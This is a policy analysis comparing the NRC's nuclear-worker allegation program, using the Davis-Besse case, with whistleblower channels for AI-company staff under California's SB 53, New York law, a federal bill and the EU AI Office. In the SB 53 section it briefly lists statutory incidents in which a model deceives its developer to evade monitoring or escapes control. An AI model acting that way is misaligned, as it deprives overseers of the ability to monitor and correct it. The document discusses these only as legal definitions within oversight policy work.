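Davis-Besse is a reactor in Ohio that FirstEnergy ran in 2002. Its fuel sits in a thick steel vessel with a removable lid called the head. The control rods move in and out through nozzles in the head. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can eat through ordinary steel if it leaks.

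In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked nozzle on the reactor vessel head when it tipped to one side. Underneath, they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches. Acid had dissolved more than six inches of steel, and only a thin stainless steel liner, not designed for the purpose, was holding back the pressure. If the liner had burst, the reactor would have started losing its cooling water. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* says that workers found the cavity by chance.

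Signs of the damage at Davis-Besse had been visible for years. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes air coolers so coated in dried acid that crews cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. Staff normally changed the filters in the radiation monitors once a month, but sometimes had to change them every day. A laboratory found rust in the filters and suggested that it came from a very small steam leak, and the company brought in extra air filters.

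During a shutdown in 2000, people inspecting the reactor head by video camera were astonished by what they called "mountains" of boric acid. A crew began washing it off, but somebody removed the cleaning equipment after the first day without consulting the engineer in charge, and the head was reinstalled on schedule with acid still on it. The plant's quality assurance department then praised the engineers for their "noteworthy persistence" in thoroughly cleaning the head. Its auditors had read the paperwork but had not looked at the head or watched the videos.

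Fear may partly explain why nobody raised the alarm. After the discovery, FirstEnergy found weaknesses in its safety culture and learned that employees lacked confidence in its ECP.

But workers had already described the acid in the corrective action program, and one report estimated that 15 gallons had come out through openings around the head. Most of those involved thought it came from a familiar kind of leak higher up, and that dry acid did little damage. Someone who believes the engineers are handling a problem has no reason to take it to anyone above them. And because the acid was already in the corrective action program, the NRC would have wanted a worker to explain what the plant was doing wrong. To do that convincingly, the worker would have needed to connect the coolers, the rust and the deposits on the head, which were mostly different people's jobs.

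The plant had also made reporting inconvenient. It cut its engineering staff from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001, and often assigned a problem to whoever had reported it. Some overworked engineers therefore did not report problems, which shows that a company can discourage reports without threatening anyone.

The task force learned that someone had apparently worried about the unfinished cleaning. The concern should have gone through the plant's ombudsman program, but the task force found no record of it in the ombudsman's files. In 1998 the ombudsman received another concern, from a worker who feared breathing in acid dust while repairing a cooler fan. The company's investigators confirmed there was acid on the cooler but didn't identify its source.

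Some NRC staff also knew about the acid. The senior resident inspector heard about the deposits on the head in 2000, thought they were unimportant and did not tell his supervisor. The supervisor already knew about the cooler cleaning and the clogged filters. He noted them in his logbook over about three years and normally raised them at regional meetings. In 2001 a visiting team read a one-line summary of a report on the deposits and chose other problems to inspect. The region thought Davis-Besse performed well and was busy with plants it considered worse.

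So the NRC's staff might have learned little new from an allegation. It could still have made a difference, because a review board would have had to discuss the acid, assign someone to look into it and send the worker an answer, steps that the inspectors' informal conversations did not require.

The NRC also came close to shutting the reactor earlier for a different reason. Cracked nozzles had turned up at similar plants, and in late 2001 the staff began preparing an order for Davis-Besse to stop operating by 31 December. After FirstEnergy sent more information, the agency let the reactor run until 16 February.

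Allegation counts gave no warning of the hole at Davis-Besse. The NRC's *Status of Allegation Program Calendar Year 2002 Annual Report* shows that the agency received one allegation from people at the site in 1998, three in 1999, none in 2000 and two in 2001. In 2002, when the hole was already public, it received 27. The median for all plants that year was four, so before the discovery Davis-Besse would have looked like a plant whose workers had fairly few concerns.

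The task force made 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page. It also judged that the agency's guidance for inspecting employee concerns and the work environment was inadequate. In September 2002, senior NRC managers proposed a rule requiring every licensee to maintain a safety-conscious work environment. The commissioners rejected it in March 2003, about a year after workers found the hole. By 2009, the NRC was satisfied that FirstEnergy had dealt with the organizational problems at Davis-Besse.

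### How long does an answer take?

The best figures on how quickly the NRC closes allegations are from 2002. That year it set a goal of closing 70 percent of technical allegations within 150 days, 90 percent within 180 days and all of them within 360. In fiscal year 2002 it beat the first two targets, closing 83 percent of 467 allegations within 150 days and about 96 percent within 180, but one took longer than 360 days. These figures exclude allegations of wrongdoing, which usually take longer.

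The same report describes a bad failure. Someone mailed an allegation to a regional inspector who was away on a temporary assignment. The envelope made it look like a routine document change, so nobody dealt with it. The review board met 101 days late, and only because the alleger had asked the resident inspectors whether they knew anything about the allegation. The agency apologized and changed how it handles incoming mail.

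Lochbaum considers timeliness the most important NRC statistic because investigations reveal what the counts leave out. When he wrote in 2013, only five allegations from 2009 were still open. But the 2024 trends report gives no closure times.

The NRC had about 80 open allegations about operating reactors at the end of June 2026, based on the totals in its table of open cases. At least two, about the Clinton plant in Illinois, dated from 2024 or earlier. A criminal case or a complaint at the Department of Labor can hold up an allegation for a long time, so old cases don't necessarily mean the NRC is too slow. Its investigators seem to be keeping up with new cases. According to Morgan Lewis, they opened 90 in fiscal year 2025 and closed 98, which was 20 percent more than they closed the year before.

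States that regulate radioactive materials under agreements with the NRC also handle allegations. In 2024 the NRC reviewed 13 of these state programs, which had received 182 allegations in a year. Its teams examined 85 of the cases and concluded that the states had responded promptly and appropriately.

Handling allegations quickly is useful only if the conclusions are correct. Between fiscal years 1998 and 2002, the time NRC technical staff spent on allegations fell from about 64,000 hours a year to 32,500. The agency attributed this partly to receiving fewer allegations, combining the work with planned inspections, and sending more of it to licensees. In 2002, the NRC's own auditors reviewed 60 allegations and gave the program an effectiveness rating of 100 percent. They checked whether staff had recorded and responded to every issue the alleger raised, so a case could pass even if the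 company had misled the NRC and the alleger was right.

### Are the people who report safe?

The NRC aims never to reveal an alleger's identity inappropriately, and it reported meeting this goal in 2002. But it counts only disclosures that its staff or the inspector general have confirmed. It does not count cases in which a manager uses the details of an inspector's questions to work out who complained.

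The record on retaliation is worse. The NRC struggles to confirm that retaliation occurred, and the Department of Labor has sometimes been extremely slow to compensate workers. GAO's *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997) examined nuclear workers' retaliation cases that the department handled from October 1993 to June 1996.

| Stage at the Department of Labor | Cases | Average time |
|---|---|---|
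| First investigation | 164 | 128 days |
| Judge's recommended decision | 118 | 271 days |
| Secretary of Labor's final decision | 217 | 3.3 years in fiscal 1994, 1.3 years in fiscal 1996 |

The Department of Labor met the law's 30-day limit for the first investigation in only 16 percent of cases. GAO could not calculate how long a whole case took, because the department's offices kept separate records that did not match. Some cases had lasted more than five years. Meanwhile the worker might be unemployed and paying a lawyer. The delays also caused the NRC to lose its chance to fine some employers, because it waited for the department's decisions until a five-year limit ran out.

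The department had become faster by the end of 1996, when the last stage took about four months. GAO's figures show how badly a legal protection can work even when the statute looks generous, but they are too old to describe what a worker would face today.

GAO also asked people what would deter employers from retaliating. The NRC's 1994 review team had proposed raising the maximum fine for retaliation from $100,000 to $500,000 a day, but the agency decided against it. Allegers and some others told GAO that $100,000 was not enough, and disagreed about whether $500,000 would be. Some thought only the threat of a plant shutdown mattered to utilities, while others thought bad publicity worked better than a fine.

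### Would they do it again?

The NRC has never had a good answer to this question. In December 1995 it sent a feedback form to 145 allegers, and 44 returned it. It kept surveying allegers for some years, but few replied, and the staff found that the answers led to fewer and fewer improvements. In October 2002 the commissioners agreed to end the surveys. The NRC still invited comments in its closure letters.

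A survey that only 30 percent of people answer is not very reliable, since those who reply may be unusually grateful or angry. The NRC could have telephoned a small sample of allegers instead. With a few hundred allegations a year, even 50 calls would have told it quite a lot.

GAO interviewed ten nuclear workers who had complained of retaliation, along with eight lawyers and officials from three utilities. The workers generally supported the changes the NRC had made since 1994, though some objected that its policy statement on raising concerns gave responsibilities only to licensees. This small group can't represent everyone who has used the program, but because they believed their employers had punished them, they had the most reason to regret using it.

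The NRC also declined to survey the wider workforce. Its 1994 review team commissioned a study from the research organization Battelle, which recommended mailing a questionnaire to workers at a sample of plants. NRC staff advised against it that November because of the cost and because they expected to get the information in other ways. Two years later, an independent group that the NRC had set up to study Millstone concluded that the agency's inspectors generally underestimated how afraid workers were. GAO then recommended a survey or some other systematic method.

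Inspectors now routinely interview workers, sometimes in large numbers, as they did at Saint Lucie and Quad Cities. This is an improvement, especially when a specialist in safety culture leads the interviews. But the NRC still seems to have no national figure for how many nuclear workers would hesitate to report a hazard, or for how many allegers wish they had kept quiet.

### Does the program reveal frightened workplaces?

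In its 2024 report, the NRC calls the allegation program "an effective tool for monitoring" the environment for raising concerns at licensed sites. Saint Lucie supports this, since a jump in allegations there pointed to the right department. But the count at Davis-Besse stayed low until the hole in its reactor head was public, which is strong evidence against the NRC's view.

NRC staff have long known that allegation counts are hard to interpret. In 1997 the NRC listed several influences on them, including how free workers feel to speak, how well they know the process, whether they fear for their jobs and how they get along with management. The staff also lacked matching figures from the companies' ECPs, which might have shown whether workers were avoiding the internal channels or had more to report.

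The agency has nevertheless tended to interpret the numbers favourably whether they rose or fell. Its 2002 report said that allegations had fallen after 1997 because licensees were creating better workplaces and more employees were using internal channels. Its 2024 report said that the recent increase had provided "valuable insight" into emerging problems, and that workers overall seemed willing to speak up. Either explanation could be right, but if the agency counts both a fall and a rise as good news, the numbers are a weak test of whether workplaces are healthy.

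Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, compares the statistics to a connect-the-dots puzzle without the numbers, from which people can draw any picture they like. He still thinks the program is important, and cites the allegations the NRC confirms and the sanctions it imposes as evidence that it takes allegations seriously. This seems fair for individual reports, since a worker who reports a specific fault that an inspector can check has a reasonable chance of getting it fixed. It's much less clear that the program can identify a plant where workers have stopped reporting faults.

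### Can the NRC's own staff disagree?

The allegation program also depends on NRC employees being willing to tell their managers that something is wrong. The resident inspector at Davis-Besse seems to have stayed silent because he thought the acid was unimportant, not because he lacked courage. Other employees have been sure the agency was making a mistake but have struggled to get it to listen, as Richard Perkins and Lawrence Criscione did over the risk of floods from dam failures.

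NRC employees who disagree with a decision can file a differing professional opinion, much as engineers at DOE sites can. The agency has been slow to resolve these objections, and *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) called for faster handling. The paper drew on a private workshop in June 2025 with former commissioners, senior leaders and staff. The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, which probably made them franker, but they were a small invited group and not a sample of the workforce.

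Filing an objection may also be risky. An earlier report by the NRC Office of the Inspector General lists a case about retaliation for a differing professional opinion. One case can't show how common retaliation is, but even a few examples can make other employees cautious.

The pressure on staff has probably increased since then. *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025) describes a presidential order of May 2025 that requires the NRC to reorganize, reduce its staff and set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions. None of its five challenges is specifically about the allegation program or staff dissent, but an engineer who has watched colleagues leave may be less willing to delay a reactor application over a doubtful calculation. The deadlines also make slow reviews of dissent more harmful, because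 if an engineer's objection succeeds only after the NRC has issued the licence, the company may already have built the reactor.

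## Where can an AI company employee take a safety concern today?

Suppose a frontier AI developer in San Francisco is about to release a model. Its safety report describes a full set of tests to check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. An engineer on the training team has seen the logs and thinks the testers ran only about half of the tests.

An AI company employee with a safety concern faces much the same problem as the technician with the generator, but she has no equivalent of the NRC to write to. As of December 2026, she can tell a manager, use the company's anonymous channel, or write to California's attorney general, a federal body or the European Union's AI Office. Whether the law protects her job depends on her role and how she words the report.

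### How concerns have come out so far

Most of the best-known warnings were made publicly, often by people who had left or were leaving. Sayidali and colleagues describe Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

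The letter's signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. In a passage quoted by LawAI, a legal research institute, they said ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

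Sayidali and colleagues also mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, a few weeks after she opposed a product launch and warned about the risks to children. OpenAI denied that the firing was connected to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. As in the Tennessee Valley Authority case, outsiders can't tell who is right, and her colleagues have to guess.

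Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic that September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, but judged current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

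An allegation program would not have been much use for the broadest of these warnings, because an inspector can't find out whether a whole industry is reckless by visiting a plant. It could help with narrower claims, such as a claim that a particular safety report is inaccurate. The person who writes a company's safety reports should know whether that is true, and could probably tell an official more about it than they could tell a newspaper.

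On 16 September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" in a letter urging Senate leaders to pass binding safety standards. The coalition left whistleblower protection out of its minimum demands and mentioned it near the end as one of several other measures that deserve attention.

### What California protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on this subject. It protects a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These incidents include deaths or injuries from losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

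California's AI whistleblower protections probably cover the people who ran the weapons tests, but probably not the engineer on the training team who noticed the problem. Contractors aren't covered because legislators removed them while the bill was pending, according to a California Legislature analysis. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

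The NRC accepts allegations from anyone. This is sensible because the people who see evidence of a risk are often not the ones responsible for it, as at Davis-Besse.

A covered employee can report two kinds of problem. One is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model also has to cause it in one of three ways:

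- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but even that standard is hard to meet when the concern is an unfinished set of tests.

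The other kind of problem an employee can report is a violation of SB 53's own safety rules, which is probably the better route in the example. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk or their compliance with the framework. If the company promised a full set of tests and ran only half, an employee can report that without predicting how many people will die.

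SB 53 therefore provides a standard somewhat like the pump's required flow rate. However, the company sets that standard itself and can lower it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The engineer can use this route too. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report violations of the law, and SB 53 preserves that protection for people SB 53 itself doesn't cover. She has a fair claim to protection if she reports that the company ignored its framework, but she may have none if she reports that the framework never required the right tests.

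A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue under the same burdens of proof that apply to nuclear workers under section 211. The court can order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. It must consider the chilling effect on other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. This is an advantage over the nuclear system, where workers have sometimes waited years for the Department of Labor to act. Developers also can't use contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports, and must tell them about their rights.

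### What happens to a report in California

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists.

A covered employee can call the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The Labor Code requires the attorney general to refer calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. For a nuclear plant, that authority is obvious, but no state agency is responsible for checking how a developer tests its models, so a report about the weapons tests might well stay with the attorney general's lawyers.

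Only the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking the safety rules in California's SB 53, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, may send employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

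OES takes reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must normally submit within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to OES, but OES is required to review only the developers' reports.

SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to OES, but an employee could easily report there by mistake because it sounds like the natural place to report an AI emergency. Someone who fills in the public form may have to rely on the general whistleblower law instead. The form is also for critical safety incidents, and an unfinished test is not one.

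From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymized information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. Until the first one appears, outsiders have no official count of how many people have reported to the office.

### Inside the company

SB 53 also requires large developers to run "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report the same two kinds of problem anonymously. The company must give the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that anyone accused in a report must be left out when that report is shared.

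California's law is stricter than the NRC's rules for nuclear plants, because the NRC doesn't require plants to run an ECP and lets them decide how often to update people who raise concerns. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits the law for its secure channel and posted notices. But the law doesn't require the investigator to be independent of the team under investigation. It also sets no deadline for the investigation, so a company could send "still looking into it" every month until after the model's release.

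Some developers had reporting channels before the law required them. OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in 2024, after the dispute over its exit contracts. Employees can report concerns to managers, to legal or personnel staff, or anonymously through the company's Integrity Line. The policy forbids retaliation and recognizes employees' right to go to a government agency.

Anthropic put its commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of published rules for managing dangerous capabilities that it has revised several times. In the October 2024 version, it promised employees an anonymous way to report possible breaches of those rules to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer could go to the board. Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

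The engineer could use either kind of internal channel, and should probably start there if the release is days away, because the people who can finish the tests work at the company. But Anthropic's arrangement has the weakness of most internal programs, because the officer who receives reports that the company is breaking its rules is also responsible for making sure it follows them.

Six companies have also promised to bring in external auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They met his AI task force on 3 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). By 31 December, each company is to have both an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants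 Until Dec 31*. The companies face no penalty for missing the deadline.

The accord is nonbinding, and the deadlines cover four of its central goals, according to a Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, besides the teams and auditors, the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews. None of the four goals is a channel for employees to raise safety concerns.

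An auditor could still informally become a channel for employees' concerns, as the consultants at Millstone probably did, though they also reported to the NRC. However, SB 53 does not list auditors among the recipients to whom an employee's disclosures are protected.

### New York

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, adds no protection for employees. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version the governor first signed, in December 2025, had a section protecting employees, contractors and subcontractors, but the March amendment removed it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million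 for later ones.

New York's ordinary whistleblower law is unusually broad, which makes up for some of what employees lost when the state dropped its AI whistleblower section. Sayidali and colleagues find that state laws mostly protect only reports of legal violations, and they single out New York as an exception. Section 740 of its Labor Law also protects employees who report a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It applies to former employees and many independent contractors too. An engineer in a company's Manhattan office might therefore be better protected than her colleague in San Francisco.

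An AI company employee would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. There are exceptions, for example if she reasonably fears that the employer would destroy evidence.

New York's Department of Financial Services will also have a new office to administer the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office could become a useful place to report concerns if it hires people who understand model testing, even though the legislature removed the section written for employees, who are the most likely to report to it.

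### The federal bill

No federal statute protects AI employees specifically. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, where PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed it in July 2026.

In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version appears to have become law. In early August, the only enacted measure listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

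The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report anything they reasonably believe to be a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act.

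An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department made no decision within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not use an arbitration clause to keep the case out of court.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support the bill but want to delete its wording about failing to respond. They argue that an employee would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could cite even a cosmetic response as a defence. This slightly overstates the problem, since the employee would only need to reasonably believe both.

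The wording has a worse effect on the first person to notice a danger. If the engineer tells her supervisor about a flaw nobody else knew of, the company has not yet failed to respond to anything. It could fire her for that conversation and argue that she had reported no violation. Congress closed a similar gap for nuclear workers in 1992 by expressly protecting complaints made to an employer.

Gitau and colleagues identify several other gaps:

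- Staff of outside organizations that test a developer's models may not count as its employees or contractors, although they are well placed to see a company misreport the results.
- The bill doesn't mention equity, which is often a large part of an AI employee's pay and was exactly what Kokotajlo stood to lose.
- It doesn't specifically protect an employee's visa.
- It protects nobody for going public, even if official routes have failed or the danger is imminent.

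The gap for outside testers will matter more once the six companies have auditors.

Employees could also misunderstand the bill's time limits. The bill allows up to six years to sue, or three from when the employee learned the relevant facts. But an employee must first complain to the Department of Labor, and for that step the bill adopts the procedures of the airline whistleblower law, which allow only 90 days. Unless Congress clarifies this, someone who relied on the six-year limit could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the right to sue.

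The bill offers no rewards. National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that some AI employees can already use the securities laws, if their company is publicly traded or registered with the SEC and breaks those laws in how it uses or markets its technology. This might work for the engineer if the company told investors that it had finished the tests, but it is an indirect way to get the remaining tests run.

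### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. In November 2025 it opened a secure website where people with a professional connection to those developers can submit reports anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it.

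Reports must concern harmful practices or possible breaches of the AI Act. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, these include breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and high-risk systems. Someone without a professional connection can use a separate complaints form, but this route is not anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page.

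The AI Office can use the whistleblower site's inbox to send an anonymous person progress updates and ask them questions. The NRC has nothing as convenient and depends on an anonymous alleger phoning again.

The European Commission launched its whistleblower tool for the AI Act before legal protection for people using it took effect. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers people who report breaches of the act from 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted that people who used the tool before that date risked retaliation, and that the Commission acknowledged this gap but stressed the tool's encryption.

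The directive is generous by American standards. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. It also protects people who go public if official channels have failed to act in time, or if the person reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent. But it operates through the national laws of EU countries, so it probably protects an employee in a developer's Paris or Dublin office but not one in San Francisco.

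### What the recipients can do

The table covers the main official bodies that might receive the engineer's report, with the NRC for comparison.

| Recipient | Technical staff | Must it investigate? | Must it reply? | Can it compel evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | SB 53 requires none | No, but must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority | No | Yes, by subpoena |
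| California OES | SB 53 requires none | No; must review developers' incident reports, may review others | No | SB 53 gives it no such power |
| Congress | Few | No | No | Committees can issue subpoenas; individual members can't |
| SEC | Mostly financial and legal | No | No | Yes, for possible securities violations |
| EU AI Office | Yes | No, it has discretion | Gives progress updates through its inbox, with no fixed deadline | Yes, including documents and access to models |
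| NRC | Yes, including inspectors at each plant | A board must decide how to evaluate each allegation | Normally within 30 days and at closure, if it knows who the alleger is | Yes |

None of the AI bodies has a procedure as detailed as the NRC's, in which a named official must bring every report to a board. This may not matter while reports are few and somebody senior reads them all. It will matter more if, in a busy month, a lawyer without technical help has to decide whether a vague or badly written report raises a real concern.

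The AI Office looks best able to find out whether the testers skipped half of the tests, because it can demand the records and has staff who can understand them. But a European office is not among the recipients SB 53 covers. If the engineer wants both a competent investigation and the best chance of keeping her job, she should probably report to the California attorney general first and then to the AI Office.

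## What is lost when no licence stands behind the channel?

Suppose the engineer in San Francisco looks further into the biological weapon tests and finds that a manager signed off on one that nobody ran. On 1 March she reports this to the California attorney general. The company plans to release the model on 15 March.

Her report resembles the technician's report about the backup generator. In both cases somebody signed for a test that never happened, and a competent person with the logs could probably check the report within a day. But her report goes to a law office, while the technician's goes to an agency that licenses his plant.

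### What any office could copy

Much of the NRC's process depends little on licences. Directive 8.8 is an instruction from the agency to its own staff, and the attorney general could issue a similar one now. It could require staff to accept a concern without proof, pass it to a coordinator within five days, and treat the missing test and the false signature as separate concerns. A panel that includes a senior official and someone who understands model testing could then decide what to do. Staff could write to the engineer at the start and end of the case, as the NRC does.

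The deadlines would have to be shorter. The NRC's review board normally meets within 30 days, and by then the company would have released the model. An AI office could treat any serious report about a model close to release as what the NRC calls an overriding safety issue.

Keeping the engineer's name hidden is mostly a matter of care. If an investigator asks only for the log of this one test, the request may point to her, because the company's systems probably record who opened that log. Asking for the logs of every test behind the release would protect her better. Public records laws could also expose her. SB 53 exempts a covered employee's report from disclosure, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the engineer works on the training team and probably isn't a covered employee, so the attorney general might have to rely on the state's general exemption for investigation files.

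Other protections need a statute, because no internal procedure can get the engineer her job back or release her from a confidentiality agreement. Some of the NRC's milder tools also work only because of its regulatory powers. For example, the NRC can write to a plant's managers that a worker fears retaliation and that it is watching, and they take the letter seriously because the NRC regulates them. An office without such powers could send the engineer a prompt and courteous closure letter that only repeats what the company told it.

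### Where the engineer's report stalls

The technician's plant has a licence whose technical specifications set how often it must test the generator and what counts as a pass. An inspector can check the log against them. California has no such rule for testing AI models, so the attorney general has to look at what the company promised.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the company's published safety framework to describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them. If the company wrote that it runs this test before every release, it has broken its framework, and *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows a penalty. In that case, the framework works much like the generator's technical specifications. But if the company promised only "appropriate evaluations", it can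 reply that it ran several others and considered them sufficient.

According to CalMatters, an earlier, stricter version of SB 53 would have made developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". It would also have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, with a summary for the attorney general. The final version has neither requirement, so a company that makes precise promises takes a bigger legal risk than one that makes vague ones.

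The engineer has a second argument if the company has publicly said that it ran the test, because SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This argument doesn't depend on how the company worded its framework, so she should mention it even if she thinks the first one is enough.

Even if a lawyer in the attorney general's office agrees that the company may have broken the law, the lawyer still has to find out whether anyone ran the test. At the nuclear plant, an inspector could go and look, because a licensee must admit the NRC's inspectors. The attorney general has no inspector at the AI company and no standing right to read its test records. The office could subpoena them, but the company's lawyers could easily spend two weeks arguing about what the subpoena covers.

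The NRC also gets answers more easily by letter. Its request for information (RFI) is only a request, but another rule lets the agency demand a written answer under oath to help it decide whether to change, suspend or revoke a licence. A plant that ignored an RFI could expect such a demand.

The NRC's main advantage over a state attorney general is that it can order a reactor to shut down. Its fines make less difference, because they are small for a large utility and the agency often issues none. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small, at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the rule covers. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* will let New York's attorney general penalize a developer for breaking its own framework as well. California's attorney general could perhaps ask a court to block the release under the state's general law against unlawful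 business practices, but would need to persuade a judge by 15 March, with little evidence beyond the engineer's account.

If the attorney general does nothing, private parties can't sue the company under SB 53's safety rules instead, as the National Law Review notes.

The attorney general also needs someone who can read the logs and judge whether the missing test was important. The NRC has such people for reactors, and federal law makes the industry pay for most of them. A legislature could impose a similar fee on AI developers without licensing them, but the attorney general's office can't impose one on its own authority. Hiring would be harder than at the NRC because the people who know most about testing frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them.

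### The power to hold up a decision

A company has most reason to cooperate with a regulator when it is waiting for permission. The NRC has a procedure for allegations that arrive then. It calls an allegation "late-filed" if it is material to a finding that staff must make before issuing a licence or certificate or allowing a step such as starting operation. The label can apply even if the person reported the problem as soon as they knew about it.

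Suppose the technician's plant is waiting for approval to restart after a long shutdown. The office handling his allegation must promptly consult the office handling the restart. If it doesn't expect to finish checking the generator or the plant to fix the problem in time, it writes an assessment of how much the problem could affect safety and recommends whether to delay or restrict the restart. When possible, it sends this assessment at least 30 working days before the plant expects to be ready. If NRC judges are hearing a related case, the staff may need to notify them too.

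The staff can still approve the restart if they can make the necessary finding despite the allegation, considering how likely it is to be true and how serious the problem would be. If the allegation doesn't bear on any required finding, they can deal with it separately. The NRC may therefore rule against the technician, but somebody has to consider the generator before the agency decides.

California law has no equivalent step for the engineer. The company decides whether to release the model, perhaps on the advice of the manager who signed for the missing test. If the attorney general reaches a conclusion in June, the company can run the test and pay a fine, but by then people may have been using the model for three months. The delay matters more if the company lets the public download the model, because it can't take back the copies.

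### Evidence that is dangerous to hold

Inspecting some of the evidence about an AI model creates a risk of theft that inspecting a generator does not.

The most sensitive item is the model's weights, the numbers that a developer produces by training it. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. An investigator should therefore almost never take a copy. Working on the company's machines would be safer, with an outsider checking that the company has provided the right model.

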